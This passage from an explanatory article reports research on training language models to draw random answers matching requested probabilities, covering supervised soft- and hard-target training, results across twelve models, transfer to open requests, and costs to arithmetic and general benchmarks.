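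The result on new families is less convincing than the others. The prompts for these families listed the valid answers, although about three quarters of the improvement remained without the list. The gains also varied by family. Excess TV fell from 0.606 to 0.139 for one family of whole numbers with steadily falling probabilities, but did not fall for another, the number of empty boxes after balls land in boxes at random.

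A model can make such gains without following the stated number. In a further experiment, the team trained a copy on a single target, the number of attempts up to the first success when each attempt succeeds 55.1 percent of the time. This removed 33 percent of the excess TV on the new families, as much as training on 240 targets from fifteen families. But when the prompt changed the success rate to 15.5 percent, the single-target model's excess TV was 0.44. A model trained on 16 success rates had an excess TV between 0.02 and 0.11 on new rates from 15.5 to 91.4 percent. Varying the number in the training prompts therefore seems to teach a model to use it.

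Methods that don't train the model did worse on the new families. Even tuning the temperature to each target removed only 19 percent of the excess TV. Verbalized sampling, in which the model lists answers with probabilities and a program draws from the list, removed at most 12 percent, and only when the program combined ten lists per target. With one list, the error was larger than for ordinary replies. Verbalized sampling may have done poorly because the models were small, since GPT-4o wrote out its targets accurately in the test described earlier.

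Model size alone didn't help either. Four untrained models with 3 to 8 billion parameters all did worse than the untrained 1.5B model on the same targets, with median excess TVs between 0.63 and 0.72.

In a separate run, Arabi and colleagues trained the same small model on 1,600 prompts from the urn and opinion tasks described earlier. Median excess TV fell from 0.33 to 0.04 on test urns and from 0.26 to 0.03 on new opinion questions. It also fell from 0.48 to 0.15 on a task absent from training, the book preferences of different groups of readers. This run lowered the model's MMLU score slightly, by 2.1 points.

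### Training on the target probabilities

If the trainer knows the requested probabilities, it can skip rewards and train the model on them directly. For a 30 percent coin, supervised training minimizes the cross-entropy

−0.3 · ln(r) − 0.7 · ln(1 − r),

where r is the model's probability of heads. This loss is 0.61 at r = 0.3, its lowest value. It is 0.69 for a fair coin and 1.19 for a model that gives heads 2 percent of the time.

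*Forcing Diffuse Distributions out of Language Models* (Zhang, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2024) used this approach to make models spread their answers over the valid options. Arabi and colleagues later used the same objective to train a supervised model for comparison. That model came closer to the target than the one trained with the witness advantage, both on the training targets and on new parameters, but it lost 10 points on MMLU and 23 on IFEval.

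Those losses don't show that supervised training must damage a model, because the team did not tune its supervised recipe to preserve general ability. The recipe used a learning rate five times higher than the reward runs did and lacked their penalty for drifting away from the original model. The 2024 method was reportedly gentler. It trained a small add-on to the network for at most 50 steps, and its developers reported little change on a test of conversation.

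### Twelve larger and smaller models

*Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* (Baldelli, Kuriakose and colleagues, 2026) provides stronger evidence on supervised training. The researchers trained 12 models from four developers, with 0.6 to 27 billion parameters. They left the original parameters unchanged and trained small add-ons called LoRA adapters. The 1,988 training prompts covered 24 families of distributions. Each prompt named a distribution and its parameters and asked for one random number and nothing else.

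The team compared two versions of the training. The soft-target version gives the model the correct probability of every next token. Suppose the valid answers are 10, 12 and 25, with probabilities of 20, 30 and 50 percent, and each digit is one token. The first digit should then be "1" or "2" with equal probability. After a "1", the next digit should be "0" 40 percent of the time and "2" 60 percent of the time. This splits a distribution over whole numbers into a series of next-digit choices that the model can learn one by one.

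The hard-target version trains the model to reproduce answers that an ordinary program draws from the distribution. For a 30 percent coin, about three in ten training replies would be "1". Each reply carries much less information than a full set of probabilities, so this version used 1,988 training steps, compared with 189 for soft targets. On four A100 processors, the median run took 18 minutes with hard targets and under 2 minutes with soft targets.

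The team held back 12 families for testing and made 1,000 independent calls at each of three parameter settings per family. Their score is the Wasserstein distance divided by the width of the target's middle 90 percent. For a bell curve, a model that always answers the mean would score 0.24, and a perfect sampler would score about 0.01. The table shows five of the models, with their median scores over these 12 families and their results on a set of short general tests, scored from 0 to 100.

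| Model | Distance, untrained | Distance, soft | Distance, hard | General tests, untrained | General tests, soft | General tests, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 0.33 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 61.9 | 58.4 | 61.6 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 68.2 | 71.9 | 72.2 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.24 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 71.6 | 67.7 | 74.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 5.17 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 48.0 | 46.3 | 46.1 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.64 | 0.15 | 0.11 | 46.3 | 33.2 | 38.9 |

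Across all models, training typically cut the distance from the target to between a quarter and a half of its earlier value. A few enormous numbers dominate the untrained Llama's score of 5.17, so the score overstates the model's usual error. Even after training, the best models are still much further from the target than a perfect sampler would be.

Training improved more than formatting. Distances also fell for several models that already gave valid numbers almost every time before training. The improvement held when the prompt changed, too. In a test of four rewordings, the trained models did better with their worst wording than the untrained model did with its best.

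One of the 12 new families was a single coin flip, with requested probabilities of 10, 50 and 90 percent. The training data included the number of heads in 5, 10, 15 or 20 flips, at probabilities that included 30 percent, so a single flip is close to what the models were trained on. The median over the 12 families doesn't show how close any model came on the coin flip.

Baldelli and colleagues also ran the 2024 method on four of the models. It improved three of them, but even with seven times as many training steps, it left next-token probabilities further from the targets than their own method did. On the benchmark from the 2024 paper, each method did better on two of the four models. The newer method's advantage may therefore depend partly on the kind of task.

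### Transfer to ordinary language, and the costs

Training on numbers also made models' answers to open requests more varied. When asked for a random day of the week, Qwen3 14B originally said Wednesday 80 percent of the time. After training, its most common answer came up about 40 percent of the time, which is still nearly three times as often as if all seven days were equally likely. Across 102 such requests, for things like cities, animals and foods, training with soft targets raised the share of distinct answers in 100 calls from 11 to 49 percent.

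Most of these requests have no stated target, so more variety doesn't mean the frequencies are right. Variety also didn't increase in every model. In Llama 3.2 3B, the share of distinct answers fell from 36 to 19 percent.

In the multiple-choice test from Zhao and colleagues, the target is an even spread of correct answers over A, B, C and D. After training, Qwen3 14B's TV fell from 0.28 to 0.18, but Llama 3.2 3B's rose from 0.07 to 0.19. GPT-OSS 20B improved from 0.17 to 0.06 with soft targets, but that figure covers only questions in the correct format, and the model produced far fewer of those after training.

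The clearest decline was in arithmetic, where average scores on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, fell substantially. Overall scores on the general tests fell for most models, especially the smaller ones, although several larger ones improved. Each of the five tests had only 100 questions, so differences of two or three points could be chance, but GPT-OSS 20B's 13-point drop with soft targets is too large to be chance.

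The researchers suggest that training on short replies without reasoning makes models less likely to work through a problem. They found little sign of broader damage to the models' language. After training with soft targets, 11 of the 12 models predicted ordinary text at least as well as before, which would be unlikely if training had flattened all their probabilities.

### Would this work on a frontier model?

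Neither paper shows this kind of training in a frontier model, and the largest model in either is Gemma 3 27B. Baldelli and colleagues switched reasoning off in the Qwen3 and GPT-OSS models, which can reason before answering, for both training and the sampling tests. In Foster's results, two models with gradual curves switched to a step when they reasoned, so a model trained to give good one-token draws might still default to the more probable answer if it reasons first.

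Supervised training is hard to extend to reasoning, because many chains of thought can lead to the same answer and the request doesn't specify a probability for each chain. The witness advantage could in principle handle this, because it requires only the final answers.

But it can't teach a model that never gives the rarer answer. If all 64 flips in a group are tails when the request is 30 percent heads, each tail gets a reward of 2 · (0.7 − 1) = −0.6. The average is also −0.6, so the update is again zero. A model that gives heads once in a thousand calls would produce at least one head in only about 6 percent of groups of 64. Gemma 4 without reasoning never chose the less probable letter in Foster's 23,040 calls, so this training would change it very little unless it learned from other kinds of request. Supervised training avoids this problem because the missing answer comes from the training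 data.
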